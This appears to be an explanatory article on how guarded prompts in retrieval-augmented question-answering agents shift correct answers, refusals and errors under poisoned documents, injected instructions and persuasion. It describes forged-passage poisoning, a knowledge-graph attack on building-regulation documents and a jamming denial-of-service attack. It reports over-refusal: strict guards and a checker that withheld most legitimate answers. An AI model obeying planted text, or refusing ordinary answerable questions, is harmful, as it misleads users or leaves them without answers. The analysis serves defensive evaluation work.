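# Refusing or Answering Under Adversarial Pressure: How Guarded Prompts Change Accuracy and Abstention

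## What is measured when a guarded agent declines to answer?

A question-answering agent is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language, usually after looking something up. It is built on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to generate text. Such agents read web pages, company files and users' messages, some of which may be deliberately false. Developers often respond by adding a line or two of instructions to distrust what the agent reads and to decline when in doubt. These instructions can change how often the agent is right, is wrong or gives no answer.

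Suppose a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. The agent fetches three documents. Two give the right year, 1889. An attacker planted the third, which gives 1899 and is worded as the correction of a common error. With no warning in its instructions, the agent accepts the correction and answers 1899. The developer then adds a mild warning that some documents may be unreliable, and the agent relies on the two documents that agree and answers 1889. Next, the developer makes the instruction strict by telling the agent to refuse if there is any doubt about the evidence. Because the documents disagree, the agent replies that it cannot give a reliable answer.

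The example is invented, and a real agent might not go through these outcomes in this order. The attacker wanted 1899 and failed under both warnings, but the user got an answer under only one. A single score would merge the attacker's failure with whether the user got an answer.

### The agent, its instructions and the pressure on it

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, write an AI assistant as a function f that maps a pair (S, I) to an output message O. S is the system prompt, a standing instruction or statement from the developer. I is the ordered sequence of input messages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first fetches documents that look relevant, and the model answers from them, so the fetched text joins the question in the input. Some agents run the search themselves. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) deals with agents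 of this sort, which can call a search tool several times before they answer.

A guarded prompt is an instruction, usually in S, that warns the model of manipulation or tells it to refuse when the evidence is doubtful. A guard level is one step in an ordered set of such prompts, from no guard to the strictest. Adversarial pressure normally arrives through I. In principle, an experiment on guards is simple. It keeps f the same, changes S from one guard level to the next, and asks the same questions once with the hostile material and once without it, which is the clean condition.

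Published prompts range from unguarded to strict. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) uses an unguarded prompt that just asks the model to answer "based on the provided context". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), quotes a light hint, "Answer the question only if answerable". Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) wrote a far stricter prompt for *RefusalBench*, their test of RAG systems. It permits an answer if, and only if, a complete and faithful one follows from the supplied passages alone, and it provides seven refusal codes for all other cases. It also forbids outside knowledge, so an agent that had learned the Eiffel Tower's opening year in training would not be allowed to use it to settle the dispute between the documents. Prompts from different studies therefore do not fall on a single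 scale of strictness, and ranking guard levels is meaningful only within one study.

The pressure comes from three sources. The first is false evidence, as in the Eiffel Tower case, where a document states something untrue and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. For example, *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection* takes 100 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions with Wikipedia passages and known correct answers. It keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly from sound passages, then adds forged passages from an attack called PoisonedRAG. The forged passages for each question support one specific wrong answer, the planted answer. False evidence can also occur without forgery. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), which concerns health questions, separates harmful documents found in its original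 collection from adversarial ones.

The second source is injected instructions, where the hostile text contains a command, such as a line on a web page telling any model that reads it to reply "1899". The attack works if the model follows the command, even if the model doesn't believe anything false. The third source is persuasion, where a speaker in the conversation pressures the agent directly. For example, a user might insist that the guidebook gives 1899, claim to be a historian, and ask again after each correct reply. A warning about unreliable documents may do little to protect against that user.

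### Three outcomes and two kinds of question

Each question ends in a correct answer, a refusal or a wrong answer. A refusal is any response that declines to answer, whatever the reason. If c, r and w stand for the shares of questions that end in each way, then

c + r + w = 1,

and a change of guard can only move questions from one share to another. When refusals rise by ten percentage points, correct and wrong answers together must fall by ten. The refusal rate by itself does not reveal the split. The guard may have silenced ten wrong answers in every hundred questions or ten correct ones, and the headline accuracy depends further on whether refused questions stay in the denominator.

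The sum works only if every response falls into one class, and many don't. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer and describe it as a spectrum. Their example of partial abstention is a reply that says it cannot answer and then supposes what the answer might be. Their list of abstention expressions also includes a cautious answer with a disclaimer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), who study questions about images in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, count any response that commits to an answer as an attempted answer, however much it hedges, and use a separate flag to record when refusal language and an attempted answer occur together. *Search Engines Never Say No* puts hedged responses to unanswerable questions in the same category as wrong ones. The response "I cannot be certain, but probably 1899" would therefore count as a refusal under one scheme and an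 error under another.

Evasive replies are harder still to label. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) concerns attacks meant to produce responses that appear to comply but tell the user nothing, such as a paragraph on the history of Paris with no year in it. Wen and colleagues count ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. A study that finds such replies needs a stated rule for labelling them, or its three shares will depend on the labeller's judgement.

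Questions also come in two kinds. Answerable questions are those the agent should answer. For should-refuse questions, the benchmark (the fixed test set and its scoring rules) defines refusal as the right response. Two kinds of question and three outcomes give six combinations, two of which are good behaviour.

| Outcome | Answerable question | Should-refuse question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Good | Normally impossible |
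| Refusal | Bad: a false refusal | Good |
| Wrong answer | Bad | Bad: a missed refusal |

Wen and colleagues leave the top right cell out of their version of this table because, they argue, a question that deserves abstention has no correct answer. That is true of a question about an event in 2050, but not of one that should be refused only because the documents lack the answer, since the model may have learned it in training. *Search Engines Never Say No* therefore keeps a separate count of correct answers to its unanswerable questions that the model gave from memory, without a supporting passage. Whether such an answer deserves credit depends on whether the agent's users need a source or only the answer.

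It is often even harder to tell whether an agent should answer or refuse when a question has been attacked. The benchmark still has a correct answer for the questions with forged HotpotQA passages, so a refusal loses credit. Muhamed and colleagues, by contrast, alter passages to make refusal correct, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. They also vary the severity of the damage, so that the agent should answer despite the defect at low intensity and refuse at medium and high intensity. The strict agent's refusal to answer about the Eiffel Tower could therefore count as a false refusal in one benchmark and a correct response in another, even if the transcript were identical.

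"Should refuse" can also describe either the question alone or the question together with the model. Wen and colleagues define abstention recall as the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, and they count wrong answers to answerable questions among those cases. The reasoning seems to be that a model should abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. Even an easy question then becomes a should-refuse question for any model that would get it wrong, so nobody can fix the label before running the test. A benchmark label fixed in advance is cruder, but it stays the same when the guard changes, which is necessary for comparing guard levels.

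### Lack of evidence and risk of harm

Agents also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Wen and colleagues sort the grounds for abstention into three perspectives. The query perspective asks whether the question, with its accompanying context, can be answered at all. The model perspective asks whether this model is likely enough to be right, and the human values perspective asks whether an answer would compromise safety, privacy, fairness or the like. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three with pairs of requests that differ in a single element:

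- **Query.** When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? More than one film has that title, so the question is ambiguous until somebody adds "2006".
- **Model knowledge.** Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? The book is fictional, and no model can know its author. With *Pride and Prejudice* in its place the question is easy.
- **Human values.** A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock counts as harmful, and one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan does not.

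The survey expresses this as a formula. For an input x and a candidate response y, let a(x) be how answerable the input is, c(x, y) the model's confidence in the response, and h the fit with human values, defined both for the input alone and for the input and response together. Each value ranges from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any of them is 0 and answers fully if all of them are 1. In all other cases, a function M, chosen by the designer, combines them into a degree of abstention.

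False documents mainly affect a, since Wen and colleagues place irrelevant context, insufficient context and conflicts of knowledge under the query perspective. But a convincing forgery can also raise c, the model's confidence in the planted answer, and a rule that abstains only at low confidence would then let the error through. A guarded prompt can be read as an attempt to change M through instructions, so that the model abstains at a lower level of doubt. However, the formula describes an idealised system, and a real model may not fully follow such instructions, so experiments are needed to measure how far it complies.

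For guarded prompts, the relevant sense of abstention is a narrower one, refusing because knowledge or evidence is insufficient or unreliable. It covers the first two perspectives but not the third. Authors use the terms differently. For Wen and colleagues, "abstention" includes declining a harmful request. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the same term for withholding a definitive answer when a query cannot be reliably resolved. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), "refusal" means declining in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. This is nearly the reverse of its use in *RefusalBench*, where Muhamed and colleagues study "epistemic" refusal and set "compliance" refusal aside. von Recum and colleagues use perhaps the plainest terms, "cannot" and "should not".

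This confusion also affects the reported numbers. A high refusal rate is desirable for requests for weapons instructions but not for ordinary trivia questions, so a rate pooled over both is a poor measure of either. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point out that the two research traditions have used separate objectives and metrics, on datasets that differ in topic and style. They also define "attack success rate" differently. In the safety work that Wen and colleagues survey, an attack succeeds when the model fails to abstain where it should. In work on planted answers, it succeeds when the agent gives the answer the attacker wanted. If an agent resists the forgery and answers 1889, the attack has failed by the second definition, but it would count as a success by the first if the benchmark had marked the question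 for refusal.

The response also doesn't always show why the agent declined. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses the label "bare" for stock refusals that give no reason, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". Suresh and colleagues class these as "generic", separate from evidence-based and safety-based refusals, and stress that a refusal does not establish that the model recognised the missing evidence. To test this, one of their conditions attaches an instruction about refusing dangerous requests to harmless questions, so any safety-based refusal must be spillover from the instruction. Likewise, if an agent under a strict guard declines the Eiffel Tower question, it may have noticed the conflicting years, or the guard may have made it more likely to decline any question.

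### Refusal as a defence

An agent that refuses to answer cannot repeat the false statement an attacker has planted. Refusal is attractive because it doesn't require the agent to tell forged documents from sound ones. A model too weak to work out that 1889 is the right answer may still be able to detect that its sources conflict. However, an agent that refuses every question also has an attack success rate of zero, even though it is useless.

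The user still does not know when the tower opened, and the forged document is still there when the next person asks. Wen and colleagues argue that abstention should lead to a further step, such as asking for more detail or searching further. A guarded agent that stops at "I cannot answer" does not take that step. Declining may still have been the better outcome, depending on how much more harmful a wrong answer would have been than no answer.

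The guard also applies when nobody is attacking, because the developer rarely knows in advance which questions will meet hostile material. Even without an attack, honest sources often disagree over small things, and a cautious agent may decline for no good reason. Some attackers also want the agent to decline. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* compares its own attack with others, including "jamming", a form of denial of service meant to stop the system from giving useful answers. An instruction to refuse at the first sign of doubt helps that kind of attacker.

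## Why can more refusals raise or lower the headline accuracy?

Evaluators treat refusals in two ways when they calculate a published accuracy. Some divide the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal gets no credit. Others divide by only the number of questions the agent answered. A guard that makes the agent refuse more often can therefore lower the accuracy under the first method and raise it under the second, for the same set of responses.

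### Four rates and a worked example

As before, c, r and w are the shares of questions that end in a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. Four rates appear most often in the literature:

- overall accuracy = c
- answered accuracy = c / (c + w)
- wrong-answer rate = w
- attack success rate = a, the share of attacked questions on which the agent gives the result the attacker wanted

The denominator of answered accuracy, c + w, equals 1 − r, which is the answer rate, also called coverage. Overall accuracy is therefore the answer rate times answered accuracy, so a reader can work out any one of these from the other two. If the agent refuses everything, answered accuracy is undefined. Where the attacker wants a planted answer, every successful attack is also a wrong answer, so a ≤ w. The gap can be large, because a confused agent often gives some other wrong answer.

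Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 attacked questions to an agent at three guard levels. The numbers are invented.

| Guard level | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Overall accuracy | Answered accuracy | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 400 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 590 | 130 | 280 | 59% | 67.8% | 28% |
| Strict | 330 | 560 | 110 | 33% | 75% | 11% |

The strict guard has the lowest overall accuracy, 33%, and the highest answered accuracy, 75%. Both were 60% without a guard, so its developer could truthfully report a gain and a critic a loss. Judged by overall accuracy, the mild guard looks almost useless because it loses one point, but it removed 120 of the 400 wrong answers. The attack success rate can't be calculated from the counts, but it is at most 40% with no guard, 28% with the mild guard and 11% with the strict one. Neither accuracy determines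 which guard is best, since a user for whom wrong answers are especially harmful may prefer the strict one.

### When refusals raise answered accuracy

Assume for now that the guard only turns some answers into refusals. Let x be the share of all questions on which it removes a correct answer, and y the share on which it removes a wrong one. Overall accuracy then goes from c to c − x, so it cannot rise.

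Answered accuracy becomes

(c − x) / (c + w − x − y),

provided the agent still answers something. Setting this greater than the old value, c / (c + w), then multiplying out and cancelling, gives

y / (x + y) > w / (c + w).

The left side is the share of newly refused questions that the agent would have got wrong. The right side is the error rate among the questions the agent answered before the guard was added, which equals its error rate on all questions if it refused none. Answered accuracy rises when the left side is larger, stays the same when the two are equal, and falls when the left side is smaller.

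In the example, the mild guard removed 10 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so about 92% of its refusals replaced errors, far above the unguarded error rate of 40%. The strict guard removed 270 correct answers and 290 wrong ones, so about 52% of its refusals replaced errors, which is still above 40% but not impressive. Refusing 560 questions at random would have left about 264 correct and 176 wrong answers, with answered accuracy unchanged at 60%. The strict guard kept only 66 more correct answers than that.

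The step from the mild guard to the strict one is more troubling because it removed 260 correct answers along with 170 wrong ones. Accuracy among the answered questions still rose from 67.8% to 75%, because 40% of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers, while only 32% of the mild guard's answers were wrong.

Refusals raise answered accuracy only if the agent's error rate on the refused questions is higher than its error rate overall, so the threshold depends on the agent. Suppose an agent answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A guard that makes it refuse 100 questions, 90 of which it would have got right, raises its answered accuracy from 95% to 95.6%. Refusals with the same 10% error rate would lower the answered accuracy of a badly misled agent that is wrong on 95% of questions. A rise in answered accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were well chosen,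 particularly for an agent that was already good.

### When the guard also changes answers

Real guards can change an agent's answers as well as make it refuse. In the Eiffel Tower case, the mild warning turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Comparing the same questions with and without the guard gives nine possible combinations of outcomes.

| Without the guard | Correct with the guard | Refusal with the guard | Wrong with the guard |
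|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No change | Correct answer lost | Correct answer spoiled |
| Refusal | Answer gained | No change | New error |
| Wrong | Better judgement | Error silenced | No change |

Only a change from a wrong answer to a correct one shows better judgement about the evidence. A change from a wrong answer to a refusal may only reflect a greater tendency to refuse. A change from a refusal to a correct answer also raises accuracy, but the agent may just be giving an answer it previously withheld.

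The change in overall accuracy is the number of questions answered correctly only with the guard minus the number answered correctly only without it, divided by the total number of questions. A guard can therefore raise both refusals and overall accuracy if it corrects more wrong answers than it loses correct ones.

The totals do not show how individual answers changed. The mild guard's 590 correct answers, 130 refusals and 280 wrong answers could come from turning 10 correct and 120 wrong answers into refusals. They could also come from correcting 60 wrong answers, turning 70 wrong and 60 correct answers into refusals, and making 10 correct answers wrong. In both cases, overall accuracy would be 59% and answered accuracy 67.8%. In the second case, the guard has helped the agent tell true documents from false ones on some questions, but a researcher would need the question-by-question results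 to notice.

### Accuracy over answered questions only

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses answered accuracy as its headline measure. The system it describes adds three components to a small language model, Llama 3 8B. The first rejects an input when the model's probabilities for its first output word are spread too widely. The second comes from training the model to state whether it is sure. The third alters the model's internal representations and never refuses. A trained router picks one component for each input. None of these components is a guarded prompt, so the study is relevant to how refusals are scored but not to how instructions affect the model.

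The attacks misspell words, swap in look-alike characters or substitute synonyms. The authors compute accuracy on the inputs that the system did not refuse, and they also report most of the refusal rates. The last column below shows the router's overall accuracy under attack, calculated from those two figures. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Undefended model | Representation component alone | Router, answered accuracy | Router, refusal rate | Router, overall accuracy |
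|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 24.5 | 76.3 | 89.4 | 81.1 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.0 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 8.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 48.0 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 11.8 |
| Social IQA | 40.6 | 75.5 | 94.1 | 96.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy improvement under attack of up to 64.92%, which is the difference on FEVER between the router's 89.38% and the undefended model's 24.46%. But the router's accuracy is calculated on only about a fifth of the inputs, while the undefended model's is calculated on all of them. When all inputs are counted, the router answers fewer questions correctly than the undefended model on all four test sets, and far fewer than the component that never refuses.

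The results are better without an attack. On CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, the router refuses less than 1% of the time, so counting refusals as errors barely changes its lead of more than ten points over the representation component. On FEVER, however, its refusal rate is 14.1%, and its accuracy falls from 95.1% on answered questions to 81.7% on all questions, level with the representation component's 81.65%. On HotpotQA, the router falls to 68.5%, compared with 79.3% for that component. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in accuracy comes with some loss of coverage.

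The paper treats refusals as undesirable on clean inputs and desirable on attacked ones. That is reasonable for a detector of attacks, but a misspelled question usually still has an answer, and many honest users misspell words. The attack success rates also need caution, because the paper defines success as an incorrect prediction, yet for several systems the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to roughly 100%. One variant on FEVER refuses 70.09% of inputs and has an attack success rate of 29.91%, which would mean it gave no correct answers, although 77% of its answers are correct. The attack success rate seems to count every input that the system failed to refuse. If so, the two columns carry the same information, and the conversions above are best read as approximate.

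### Refusals counted as failed attacks

Under the usual definition of success for attacks that plant an answer, a refusal and a correct answer both count as failed attacks. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), Yingyan He measured how much this can distort a result. The hypotheses and thresholds were registered before the first attack. The thesis concerns LightRAG, an open-source system that answers from text passages and from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations that a language model extracts from the documents. The documents were UK government guidance on building regulations, and the 150 test questions mostly ask for values that a scorer can check, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

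The attacker could add documents but not change the model. With five forged passages per question, an attack on the text succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets, and an attack on the relations in the graph succeeded on 22. The defence experiments all used the graph attack, on an index where 72 questions had forged material and 78 did not. The system answered each question three times in each configuration. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the planted value, matched none of the required values and was not a refusal.

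The defence has three layers, and the experiment tested all eight combinations of them on and off. The retrieval layer ranks passages partly by whether their source document is on a list of approved files. The graph layer deletes relations that contradict a table of official values. In the generation layer, a separate, smaller model checks the finished answer, judging whether the evidence cited for each sentence supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Unless the evidence supports the sentence and nothing contradicts it, the system withholds the answer and returns a cautious reply that tells the user to consult the original text. The answering model receives no instruction to be suspicious, so the study cannot show how a model reacts to a guarded prompt, but the refusals create the same measurement problem.

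| Layers in use | Attack success | Refusal, attacked | Overall accuracy, attacked | Answered accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.897 |
| Generation | 0.046 | 0.722 | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| Retrieval and generation | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.194 | 0.840 | 0.321 |
| Retrieval | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.923 |

The clean questions here are the 78 that have no forged passages of their own, but they use the same poisoned index. An answer that gives only some of the required values does not count as correct. This is one reason more than half of the undefended answers fail, even though the attacker's value replaced the right one in only 16% of responses.

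The generation layer reduced attack success by about 70%. This met the registered criterion, which required the defended rate to be at most half the undefended rate and at most 0.10, making the limit 0.079 here. But the layer also refused 72% of the attacked questions. Correct answers fell from 91 of 216 to 10, which was also the number of attacks that still succeeded. Accuracy on the clean questions fell from 0.897 to 0.154.

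These figures also show refusals lowering accuracy, in line with the sign rule. The undefended system's error rate was 58%. If the generation layer did nothing except withhold answers, 81 of its 156 refusals replaced correct answers and 75 replaced incorrect ones. Only 48% of the refused questions would therefore have been answered incorrectly, compared with 58% overall, and answered accuracy fell from 0.421 to 0.167. This reconstruction is approximate because each configuration generated fresh answers, but the checker seems to have withheld correct answers somewhat more readily than incorrect ones.

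According to He, the refusals had a partly technical cause. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and rejected almost everything that the text did not state literally. Poisoned evidence also supports the poisoned answer, so a checker of this kind can approve it. In the registered runs, the checker never found a contradiction, and every withheld answer followed a verdict that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. The experiment therefore does not show how well a better-connected checker would detect false claims.

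Combining the retrieval and generation layers cut overall accuracy to 0.194, less than half of what the system achieved with no defence. Reporting only the attack success rate of zero and the answered accuracy of 0.840, the most flattering pair of results, would make this look like an excellent defence. The checker's refusals did not raise answered accuracy, which was already 0.857 with the retrieval layer alone. Adding the checker removed roughly 143 correct answers and 23 incorrect ones, so 14% of the new refusals replaced errors. Random refusals would have done about as well, because the error rate before the checker was almost exactly the same.

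The retrieval layer on its own cut attack success to 0.023 and refused nothing. It doubled the number of correct answers to attacked questions, so it must have turned some wrong answers into correct ones. The layer excluded any passage from a file missing from the approved list, whether the content was true or false, so this gain does not mean that the system became better at judging documents. In the main experiment, every genuine document was on the list. A variant of the layer that searched the graph differently lost 32 points of accuracy on an unpoisoned index. In a later test with a genuine amendment left off the list, the system still answered 17 of 20 dependent questions correctly, against 16 when the amendment was listed. But the amendment's wording had mostly reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which the layer does not filter and which could also carry forged claims.

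Six of the seven defended configurations met the registered criterion. Four of them did so by refusing between 68.5% and 79.6% of attacked questions, and all four included the generation layer. Two later batches, run after corrections to the code, produced the same division. The thesis concludes that a low attack success rate means little unless the refusal rate and clean accuracy are reported with it. The evidence for this is strong within the experiment, but it comes from one system, one answering model and a test set that the thesis's author wrote.

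A high refusal rate also makes later tests less informative. In a follow-up, He tried forged passages designed to get past the checker and found no significant gain for the attacker. But with only the generation layer on, the system answered just 5 of 213 attempts under the ordinary attack used for comparison, so the test had little chance of detecting a stronger attack.

Answers marked correct can also mislead. In three further cases, the attacker forged a notice that an amendment had changed a value. All 18 responses presented the false value as current, but many also included the old, true value, and the scorer marked them correct. Removing refusals from the calculation would not have exposed this problem, because the system had not refused.

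### Scorers and test sets that reward refusals

Some scorers give credit for a refusal. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI agents, describes one such scorer for LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. The scorer uses F1, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version that Joshi ran, modelled on the official one, a refusal can also earn credit if the reference answer does not appear word for word in the retrieved material.

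Rewarding refusals makes sense for the 446 LoCoMo questions that are meant to provoke a false answer, but not for ordinary questions whose evidence is paraphrased. If the reference answer is "got married in June" and the conversation contains "we tied the knot in June", the scorer doesn't find the exact words and may reward an agent for declining. A strict guard could then raise the agent's F1 on questions that the agent should have answered.

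Joshi's correction, refusal-aware F1, leaves the score unchanged when the agent answers and sets it to 0 when the agent refuses. The formula does not distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so it suits only answerable ones, and the paper describes its use that way. It amounts to overall accuracy with partial credit for partly matching answers. Because a refusal and a completely wrong answer both score 0, Joshi recommends tracking refusal rates separately. The paper uses the measure as a diagnostic. The headline result, 90.19% on the 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions, comes from a language model's judgments of the answers.

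Model judges that score answers on a numerical scale can also rate refusals too highly. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports an audit of 192 refusals scored this way. Under the rubric, a refusal should score between 1.0 and 1.5, and 82.8% of them did, but 9.4% scored 2.0 or more and 3.1% scored 3.0 or more. The average was 1.27, so the total inflation was small, but it would grow with the refusal rate, which differs between guard levels.

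The make-up of the test set can have a larger effect. If a benchmark counts refusals of should-refuse questions as correct, an agent that always refuses gets a score equal to the share of those questions in the test set. *CoMem* (2026), which compares ways of handling long inputs, scores all 1,986 LoCoMo questions and marks the 446 should-refuse ones correct if the response is a refusal or is empty. An agent that refused every question would therefore score 22.5%. Two of the six methods compared scored lower, at 22.2% and 16.1%. The best method scored 38.3% overall, although it gave an acceptable response to only about 11 of the 446 should-refuse questions. Its score on the answerable questions alone works out to 48.6%.

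Other evaluators handle the same 446 questions differently. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a critique of memory benchmarks, notes that 444 of them have an empty reference answer, and argues that published scores for this category do not measure refusal behaviour. The objection applies to scorers that compare a response with the reference. The rule in *CoMem* avoids that comparison, but it also gives credit to a system that returns nothing because of a fault. Joshi follows the common practice of leaving the category out. Refusing these questions can therefore raise a LoCoMo score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the evaluator treats them.

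With the invented guards, whether more refusals raise or lower the score depends on how many should-refuse questions the test includes. Suppose the developer adds such questions to the 1,000 answerable ones, and the agent refuses 10% of the added questions with no guard and 90% under the strict guard. The score now counts correct answers plus proper refusals. The strict guard lowers the score from 55.5% to 38.2% when 100 questions are added, but raises it from 41.3% to 54.4% when 600 are added. The break-even point is about 338 added questions, roughly a quarter of the enlarged test. The agent behaves the same way on each kind of question in both tests, and the strict guard still produces 270 fewer correct answers than no guard.

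## When is refusing better than answering?

Refusing is better than answering when the agent is likely enough to be wrong and a wrong answer does enough harm. Neither overall accuracy nor answered accuracy measures this harm. A user who puts a number on it can calculate their own ranking.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The error penalty λ (lambda) is the cost of one wrong answer in units of the value of one correct answer. If the agent has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

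p − λ(1 − p).

A refusal always scores 0, so answering is better only if this expression is above 0, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the agent should always answer. If it has a 70% chance of giving the right year for the Eiffel Tower, it should answer when the penalty λ is 1 and decline when λ is 3.

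*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Chow's rule, which has the same form, is that a classifier should reject an input if the probability of its best guess is below a threshold. How bad an error is relative to a rejection determines that threshold.

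The rule works only as well as the agent's estimate of p, and a convincing forgery can make the agent too sure of the planted answer.

### Choosing a guard level

A developer rarely knows p for each question but can count outcomes. The total score is the number of correct answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones. For the 1,000 attacked questions of the earlier example, this gives:

| λ | No guard | Mild guard | Strict guard | Refusing everything |
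|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 590 | 330 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 310 | 220 | 0 |
| 2 | −200 | 30 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | −600 | −250 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −3,000 | −1,930 | −660 | 0 |

The best guard level depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. The unguarded agent scores highest when λ is below about 0.08, the mild guard scores highest from there to about 1.53, and the strict guard scores highest above that. But when λ exceeds 3, an agent that refuses everything outscores even the strict guard, because only 75% of the strict guard's answers are right, which is below the break-even probability. A developer for whom errors are that harmful shouldn't use this agent for these questions.

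Moving from the mild guard to the strict one loses 260 correct answers and avoids 170 wrong ones, and the figure of 1.53 is the ratio of the two. The agent would have answered 60% of the newly refused questions correctly, so refusing them is better only if the break-even probability is above 60%. The sign rule for answered accuracy compared the same refusals with the agent's error rate, which does not depend on how much errors harm the user.

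Some defences are never the best choice, however heavily wrong answers are penalised. In He's experiment with poisoned building regulations, the undefended system gave 91 correct and 125 wrong answers to attacked questions, while the sentence checker on its own gave 10 correct and 50 wrong. The checker scores higher than no defence only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 1.08. Both scores are then negative, so refusing every question would score higher than either.

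The calculation also depends on how often attacks happen, because the guard is always on. Suppose a guard prevents 100 errors in every 1,000 attacked questions and loses 20 correct answers in every 1,000 clean ones. If one question in a hundred is attacked, the guard loses about 20 correct answers for every error it prevents, so it is worth having only if λ is above roughly 20.

### Scores that separate refusals from errors

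SimpleQA, a well-known test that Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as having 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that two annotators verified independently.

SimpleQA also has a combined measure, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and answered accuracy. In the notation used here it equals 2c / (2 − r), or c / (c + w + r/2), so a refusal adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. The example's three guard levels score 60%, 63.1% and 45.8%, so the mild guard is best. The F-score also implies an error penalty, because answering one more question raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. For an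 agent with an F-score of 60%, the break-even probability is 30%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43. For an agent with an F-score of 10%, it is only 5%. The F-score therefore rewards guessing more in weaker agents, and the implied λ can never exceed 1.

Most benchmarks don't penalise errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular ones and found that nine use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the case λ = 0. The model's best guess might earn the point and a refusal can't, so refusing is never the best strategy, whatever the model believes. Developers train and select models partly on such scores, which the paper argues is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may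 still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and includes a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. That penalty is λ, and the formula comes from solving the decision rule for λ. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams work like this, including the Indian engineering entrance test and, formerly, the American SAT.

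Such an instruction is similar to the guarded prompt, except that it specifies the penalty for a wrong answer. Without a specified penalty, an instruction to refuse "if there is any doubt", read literally, implies a break-even probability close to 100% and a very large λ, which is probably more than most developers intend.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in a follow-up article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy. When the questions include the scoring rules for errors and refusals, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two. Its lower accuracy on the usual test therefore came at least partly from caution.

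The same article tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would reject it.

Separating refusals from errors doesn't help if readers mix up the denominators. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which have different denominators. The website Live in the Future lists 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5, and about 57% and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. It divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate by its accuracy and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one.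 That is impossible, because a model that gets 57% of questions right can get at most 43% wrong, or 0.75 wrong answers for every correct one.

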